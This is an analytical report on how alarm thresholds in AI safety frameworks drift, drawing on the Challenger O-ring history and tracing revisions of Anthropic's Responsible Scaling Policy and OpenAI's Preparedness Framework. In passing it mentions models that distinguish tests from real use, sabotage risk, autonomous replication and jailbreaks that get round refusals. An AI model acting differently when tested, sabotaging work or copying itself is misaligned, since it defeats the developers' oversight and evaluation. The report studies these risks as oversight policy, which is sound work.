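# Provisions adopted by AI developers and governments to keep alarm thresholds from drifting, 2023–2026

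## How alarm thresholds slide, and five tests of a provision against it

An alarm threshold is the level of capability, behaviour or harm at which someone must act, report or stop. Since 2023, AI companies and several governments have written down many such thresholds. For example, a company promises stronger safeguards once a model has a certain dangerous capability, or a law requires the company to report a certain kind of incident. Thresholds are known to loosen gradually (drift) as people who see many warning signs and no disaster get used to the signs (habituation). AI development creates many opportunities for both, because developers release new models every few months and their tests keep turning up misbehaviour that does no serious harm.

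### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; laws define them by computing power and sometimes by revenue. Every major frontier developer publishes a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, reports that they all have the same core. Each developer defines capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities. It then promises to test whether a model has reached one and specifies what follows if it has.

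The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the underlying idea that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. The hard part is choosing X, and Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six future abilities that might deserve such a commitment. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied.

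The first frameworks appeared in 2023. Governments met for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, then again in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. After Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that the Bletchley governments had requested, says that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 the report found that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law. It also found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. By September 2026, when Zhu wrote, both the EU and California had rules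 on what a developer must do when it revises its framework.

### The Challenger O-rings

The best-known study of drift is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew. Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for an organisation coming to treat departures from its own standard as normal. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced it to a joint in the right solid rocket motor. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, one a backup to the other, but on Challenger the seals failed and hot gas burned through.

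Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the tolerable amount of erosion was zero. The Presidential Commission reconstructed how that limit changed.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. When two more primary rings eroded on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol responded with an analysis showing that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure in the laboratory. NASA kept flying on that basis. The limit on acceptable erosion had moved from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about five per cent.

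In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far (53°F at the joint), engineers found that soot had blown past primary rings and that heat had reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas that passed it eroded the backup ring too.

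This did set off an alarm, a launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put on all later flights and then waived six times in a row. On 23 January 1986 staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, by mistake according to Mulloy, so Challenger flew five days later without a waiver. The joint temperature was 31°F. The night before, managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, which show no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

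Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, called the sequence "a kind of Russian roulette" in which the shuttle flies with eroded rings, nothing happens, and people lower their standards a little for the next flight. Vaughan (2004) rejects that account in *Theorizing disaster*, which looks back on her own research. She began by looking for misconduct but dropped the hypothesis when she found that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. A waiver was a signed document recording an extra review. The words "acceptable risk" appeared in the charts for other shuttle components too, because everyone understood the vehicle to be experimental. More than 700 parts shared the O-rings' failure category. The engineers who argued against launching Challenger had also written the earlier analyses that cleared the rings.

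In Vaughan's reconstruction, every round had the same five steps: a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The successful flight then became a precedent for the next round, so no single decision looked reckless. Each departed only slightly from the standard the previous one had set. The signs were also hard to read. Some were mixed (a damaged flight, a fix, then several undamaged flights), some looked like freak events, and in the end they were routine. One of the fixes helped make them routine. Engineers raised the air pressure in the seals' leak test, which blew holes in the protective putty. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle-ring trouble went from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent.

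The Commission and Vaughan disagree more about blame than about what happened to the limit. One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight went up as experience of erosion went up, and Mulloy agreed in the case of the ring that never sealed. Vaughan's account is more troubling for anyone designing a threshold, because punishing rule-breakers does nothing to stop a slide in which everyone follows the rules.

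NASA reorganised its safety offices after the Challenger disaster in 1986 but still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off one particular spot on a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had come to regard foam loss as ordinary.

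### How a threshold slides

The easiest kind of drift to spot is a rewritten text. NASA's limit went from zero to 0.090 inches on paper, with reasons attached.

People can also read a text more loosely without changing its wording. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the shuttle's booster joint as one without a dependable backup, yet managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept relying on the second O-ring for three more years.

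Changing the measurement has the same effect and is less noticeable. Mulloy told the Commission that the safety margin had been a factor of two and a half. He got that figure by comparing the worst erosion seen in the joints between motor segments, 0.053 inches, with the 0.125 inches that a ring had lost in a test while still sealing. The flight reviews had used 0.090 and 0.095 inches, which gave a margin of five per cent.

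The bar for reporting an anomaly can also rise. NASA came to track only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so once a kind of damage had occurred often enough, it dropped out of the reports. An AI developer that logged only new kinds of misbehaviour would likewise stop recording the kinds that recur.

The remaining kind needs no change to any text, test or reporting rule. People compare each new case only with the last one, and a little arithmetic shows how far that can go. Suppose a developer runs one unchanging test on five successive models, and they misbehave in 5.0, 5.9, 7.0, 8.2 and 9.7 per cent of trials. (The figures are invented.)

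| Model | Misbehaviour rate | Rise over previous model | Rise over first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 5.9% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 19% | 40% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 17% | 64% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 18% | 94% |

A rule that raises the alarm when the rate rises more than 20 per cent over the previous model never fires, although the rate nearly doubles. A fixed limit of 8 per cent fires at the fourth model. The 20 per cent rule would have fired at the third model if the developer had measured from the first model instead of the previous one, so the fault lies in the moving baseline. If a rule allows a rise of *r* per release, the rate can grow by a factor of (1 + *r*)ⁿ over *n* releases without any alarm. At 20 per cent and ten releases, that factor is about 6.2, enough to take a 5 per cent rate to 31 per cent.

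Chance also makes the slide harder to detect. With 1,000 trials per model, each step in the table is about one standard error, the ordinary size of random variation, so an honest analyst could dismiss every step as noise. The rise from the first model to the fifth is about four standard errors, which is very hard to dismiss.

A fixed limit works only if the test stays the same and the models do not learn to recognise it. Even then, somebody can raise the limit from 8 to 10 per cent in the week the fourth model arrives.

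The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the fixed baseline much further, proposing to hold today's models to the commitments people would have written a few years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause as soon as an AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and models have since shown such behaviour or come close. But these commitments are imagined, so whoever reconstructs them has a lot of freedom in deciding what people in 2020 would have signed.

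### When a change is not drift

Those people would also have known very little, because anyone who sets a threshold before the capability exists is guessing. Some guesses turn out wrong, and a test may measure something unrelated to the danger or a safeguard may prove useless. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favors moving early and correcting later, since releasing first versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. A company that could never relax a threshold would also have good reason to write it vaguely, or not to write it.

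Not every loosening of a threshold is drift, so justified changes have to be told apart from the rest. The subject of the evidence matters more than whether there are reasons for the change, since NASA had reasons every time, backed by laboratory data. A finding about the hazard itself can justify a new limit. The observation that nothing has gone wrong yet is much weaker evidence, and NASA relied heavily on it. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Timing also matters. A developer that revises a threshold between models, before it knows which side the next one will fall on, deserves more trust than one that revises it when a finished model is already over the line. Outsiders can judge the evidence and timing only if they can see what changed. Zhu, drawing on earlier researchers, observes that without a log of changes nobody outside the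 company can distinguish adaptation from weakening.

### Five tests

The shuttle record suggests five questions to put to any provision that might hold a threshold in place.

1. Who can move the threshold, and who finds out? Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the six waivers.

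2. Does it trip on precursor events, or only on harm? A precursor event causes no serious harm but shows how serious harm could come about. Every eroded ring before 1986 was one. A threshold that waited for injuries would have tripped for the first time on the day Challenger broke up. The 1985 launch constraint does well here, since damage to a backup ring was enough to trigger it, and it failed for other reasons.

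3. Does anyone who is not habituated see the evidence? Vaughan's name for the obstacle is structural secrecy: the organisation's own structure hides how serious a problem is, without anyone concealing anything. At NASA thick packs of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Fresh eyes are not sufficient by themselves. As Vaughan, in *System Effects*, points out, newcomers who object may give in once they learn the local logic, and NASA's safety offices drew their funds from the very activities they were overseeing. A useful outsider needs direct access to the evidence and an income that does not depend on the answer.

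4. What must happen when it trips? "Launch constraint" sounds like a stop. In practice, Mulloy explained, it meant presenting data at the next readiness review on whether the damage still lay within past experience. A threshold that obliges people only to hold a discussion can trip any number of times and change nothing.

5. Does a comparable record survive over time? The link between cold and ring damage was sitting in NASA's own flight history, but nobody had set the damaged flights beside the undamaged ones. The Presidential Commission listed inadequate trend analysis among the faults of the safety programme. For AI the equivalent is a longitudinal baseline, meaning the same measurement made in the same way on successive models, with the old results kept. A developer that replaced its test with every release could not draw up the table of five models at all.

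## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: nine versions of one set of thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that it was the first safety framework published by an AI developer. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and five of the nine versions appeared within four and a half months in 2026.

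Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. The company bound by the thresholds can therefore move them, but it must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions on its policy page, most of them with the changes marked.

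### Levels, a pause and a buffer

In version 1.0, Anthropic arranged models and their safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. When a model became capable enough for the next level, that level's safeguards had to be in place. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had worked out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because such models were still several generations away. But it promised to define the tests for each level by the time it was building models at the level below.

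Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards were not ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

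To get early warning, Anthropic had to test its models every three months and design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute expected to make it dangerous. Effective compute measures the scale of training, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Models keep improving between tests, so without this buffer a model could reach the dangerous level a week after passing, and nobody would find out until the next round.

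### Version 2.0 and the missed requirements

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, with a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses. It finished one set of tests three days late, and it replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic could not predict a buffer with any confidence.

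Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, which is probably right, but it responded to three of them by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and replaced the buffer with a general duty to estimate informally how further scaling would affect a model. In the fourth case, the weak testing techniques, Anthropic promised to change its practice by keeping track of the gaps, but it also dropped an earlier requirement to spend 1 per cent of compute on drawing out abilities.

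Anthropic seems to have dropped the buffer after learning from experience, since it had promised a measurement that it turned out not to know how to make. Doubling the interval between assessments from three months to six is harder to defend as a response to a three-day delay. Anthropic argued that quarterly deadlines had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That may well be true, but the new rule allowed a model to go six months without a full assessment if its effective compute had grown less than fourfold.

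In the same revision, Anthropic stopped using autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, as it had been in version 1.0. The term refers to an AI system that copies itself to other computers, obtains money and computing power, and keeps going without human help. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. This argument does address the hazard, and Anthropic made it before it had judged any model to have crossed the threshold, but the changelog contains no evidence for it.

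Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. Instead, it had to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed one. This put the burden of proof on the company and made the policy stricter. But Anthropic no longer had to run the same tests on successive models, which makes them harder to compare.

Anthropic also widened the narrow emergency exception. A footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. This turned the exception into a marginal-risk clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a safeguard by pointing to its competitors. Williams and Freund observe that the footnote made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

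### Two amendments before ASL-3

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would do better to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The promise was about to fall due, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time seven weeks later, on 22 May, with Claude Opus 4. By then it had thresholds beyond ASL-3, some of them added in version 2.1, but it had written only that it planned to give more information about ASL-4 safeguards in a future update. It never gave that information, and version 3.0 has no ASL-4.

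Version 2.2 added a single footnote on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to withstand, and the footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

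Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk ASL-3 was meant to address. That risk was large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons, which they would more likely get by tricking a public model than through an employee who stole one. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 or 2024. It wrote it down in the week before it had to meet the standard, when it must have known which attackers it could stop. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at the time and later led the rewrite, has said that some staff had understood ASL-3 to cover technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. A reader could accept Anthropic's justification and still count version 2.2 as drift because of its date.

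The activation went as the policy's designers had hoped. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the rule from version 2.0, that was enough for activation, even without proof that the model could help.

### A threshold that was hard to rule out

The threshold for AI research, which Anthropic had split in two in version 2.1, caused more trouble. A model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At AI R&D-4, the company had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

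For a while Anthropic could easily rule out both thresholds, because a model that failed at software tasks lasting two to eight hours was not going to replace a researcher. Once models could do such tasks, someone had to judge directly whether a model could do a junior colleague's whole job. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder, as it had already noted with Opus 4.5, and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

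Anthropic did not want to rely on those judgements alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. These reports cover much the same ground as the affirmative case, so Anthropic was doing a good part of what AI R&D-4 required without declaring that a model had reached it. This was a better response to an unclear warning sign than NASA's handling of its O-rings. But under version 2.2, doubt was supposed to count as a crossing, and Anthropic acknowledged growing doubt about Opus 4.6 while still recording that it had not crossed the threshold.

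Two weeks later AI R&D-4 no longer existed.

### The end of the pause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a three-column table of capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low if every developer followed them, but it does not commit to following them on its own.

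Most of the demanding safeguards ended up as recommendations. At the threshold for automated research, for example, developers should be able to protect their models from thieves backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to run exploratory security projects, keep central logs of all important development work and use AI to search them for problems, systematically test how its models behave, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish reports. Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already had.

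Williams and Freund put the change in terms of the starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. Now it starts lower and goes higher only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out when it will delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
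| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy and says it is likely enough to prepare for. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay in such a race, although version 3.1 added a reminder that it is still free to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Since version 3.0,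 whether Anthropic holds a model back has depended almost entirely on its willingness to do so.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. System cards never had to include this, and they mostly left out models the company used only internally.

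The policy also sets rules for how Anthropic may use marginal-risk analysis in the reports, meaning the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic concludes that the industry poses a high absolute risk and goes ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe how much the comparison mattered, set out the benefits, and list what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own share is small.

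That last rule guards against habituation, because a company that has to keep stating the absolute risk cannot quietly get used to considering only the relative risk. But the rule does not limit the absolute risk. If several developers each justify their models by pointing to the others', the risk can keep rising as they compete, even if they document it fully.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists near its start the changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to thresholds. Fewer people now see the unredacted reports. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance had a right to them, but since version 3.4 Anthropic has had to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to share as widely in a company growing so fast.

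The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but it grades itself on them and has pledged to try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to reach it. This is the policy's most explicit rule against drift. The record so far is good. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking Claude's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set this goal in February 2026, with only moderate confidence of meeting the 1 January 2027 deadline, and finished on 6 October. It has also added goals, including a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development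 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic both chooses and grades the goals, and one of the first it completed, in April 2026, required only that it had launched some research projects.

### Was version 3.0 a retreat?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says it had hoped in 2023 that governments would step in by the time models reached the higher thresholds. It says they moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had sketched for those levels might be impossible for any single company to implement. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

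This may be a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't show whether the thresholds were set at the right level. Nobody at Anthropic argued that a model able to do the work of the company's researchers was less dangerous than it had seemed in 2023.

Anthropic also found that the thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It had expected a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result does not persuade them. Yet under version 2.2 ambiguity counted against the company, which is why Anthropic activated ASL-3,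 whereas under version 3.0 it mostly leads to a longer discussion in a Risk Report.

Karnofsky argued that under the old policy, finding that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, with little benefit to the public if nobody else stopped. As a result, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure. He thought the ASL-3 goals had worked because they were difficult but achievable, while the ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that they mainly distorted the company's priorities. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one.

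The pressure he describes is a real weakness of strict thresholds. The more a company stands to lose by crossing a threshold, the more tempted it is to interpret its test results leniently. One remedy is to remove the harm to the company. Another is to have outsiders review the results, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required this only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried that without the pause Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would loosen their own frameworks and skip the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap. But they had never really expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest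 statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep.

An empty promise is worth little, but the promise to pause had some effect. Karnofsky felt that the prospect of a pause was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0 loosened the policy. Anthropic announced the change openly, argued for it carefully, and made it for competitive reasons. Habituation seems to have had little to do with it. Some smaller changes came without explanation, including the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds, which Williams and Freund identified.

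### The threshold for new weapons

Version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, was the first since version 3.0 to change the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.2, a month earlier, had dealt only with the Trust and outside review. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. A model now crosses it only if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

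The new wording raised the bar for capability, since replacing a world expert is much harder than giving significant help, but lowered the bar for harm, since a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 now suffices. Anthropic said it wanted to track the actual threat more closely, and the new wording does describe something a tester could look for.

A footnote to the new text fixes the baseline as the team's prospects in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The help that people already get from later models therefore does not reduce the measured gain from the next one.

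### What counts as doubling

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. The table gives the successive definitions in short form.

| Version | A model or models cross the threshold if ... | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), AI R&D-4 | they can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | one junior employee |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | a model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one | the pace of 2018–2024 |
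| 3.1 (April 2026) | they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | the pace expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | as in 3.1, but the pace must be double both of two comparison rates | the pace expected without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |

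The largest jump is between the first two rows. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously used the two-years-in-one test to define AI R&D-5, the higher threshold. In version 3.0 it kept the higher threshold and deleted the lower one, which it had just struggled to rule out. A new threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage partly replaced the deleted one. Anthropic promised to report on the sabotage risks, but no longer promised to show that it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

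Readers then pointed out that the new wording had two meanings. AI might double the rate at which models improve, or it might double the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the rate of improvement and explained it in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Double the rate means two normal years in one, so growth of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. (Growth of 18-fold, which sounds like double, would be only about 1.3 years' worth.)

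The same figures show how much the choice matters. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as usual, effective compute would grow 27-fold (9 × 3) in a year, as much as in one and a half normal years. To reach 81-fold through algorithms alone, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, but the change settled an ambiguity in favour of the reading that is harder to satisfy. Anthropic also made the threshold easier to reach by adding the test about replacing its staff and by counting progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

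Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, raised the threshold again. The numerical test in version 3.1 was met if AI made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. For example, if progress without AI would have slowed to half that earlier pace, AI tools that brought it back up would have met the test in version 3.1. To meet the test in version 3.4, they would have to make progress four times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The trend must also now seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, where before it was enough that it "could".

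Anthropic openly discussed the example of steady progress in its changelog. It wrote that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway AI self-improvement, which has not happened if overall progress is steady. This reason concerns the hazard, and it restores something like the historical comparison that Anthropic had dropped in version 3.1. The timing is harder to defend, because the next Risk Report assessed models as they stood on 15 July, one week after the change.

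### November 2026

In the public version of that report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with details that emerged from the private version. There Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had read the private report, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. An estimate that close to the threshold cannot show whether a company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI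 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR separately estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced its own determination that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An earlier filing had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states with some uncertainty that this model does not meet it. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's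 direction.

Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to admit crossing a threshold once the admission no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic's November determination supports this prediction, particularly because the company made it before any released model had clearly crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's public wording in August counts against the prediction, because the company denied crossing the threshold more firmly than its private estimate justified, even though an admission would not have forced a pause.

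The admission had much smaller consequences than it would have had under the old policy. In 2025 Anthropic would have had to secure a model that accelerated research this much against theft by states before deploying it. Version 3.4, still in force at the start of December 2026, requires Anthropic to keep its logs, pursue its security projects, test its models' behaviour and report on all of it. Whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends on what it believes about its competitors.

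## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model rated Critical

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development at the highest danger level, Critical, and one of its models reached that level in the summer of 2026.

### From four levels to two

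The first version, a beta, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were all medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were all high or lower.

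OpenAI planned to get the second rating by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model. This was the weak point, because a model that refuses a test question scores badly on it even if a persistent user could get the answer with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called this approach "deeply confused", and OpenAI called it flawed when abandoning it. The post also accused OpenAI of ignoring its promises in the beta to have independent third parties audit its ratings and to test versions of its models that it had trained further for misuse.

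Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. It keeps only the High and Critical levels because OpenAI had found the lower two of no practical use. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

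OpenAI replaced a maximum rating with a judgement about whether its safeguards are good enough. The critic objected that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any level of danger, and that OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be.

Version 2 also changed which dangers OpenAI tracks. A danger now has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
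- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or beyond remedy.

Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication to a list of research topics without thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

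The critic thought this was right. But the fifth criterion excludes any harm that is both slow and repairable, however large it becomes, and people get used to slow harms most easily. In May 2026, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers part of this excluded category, harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

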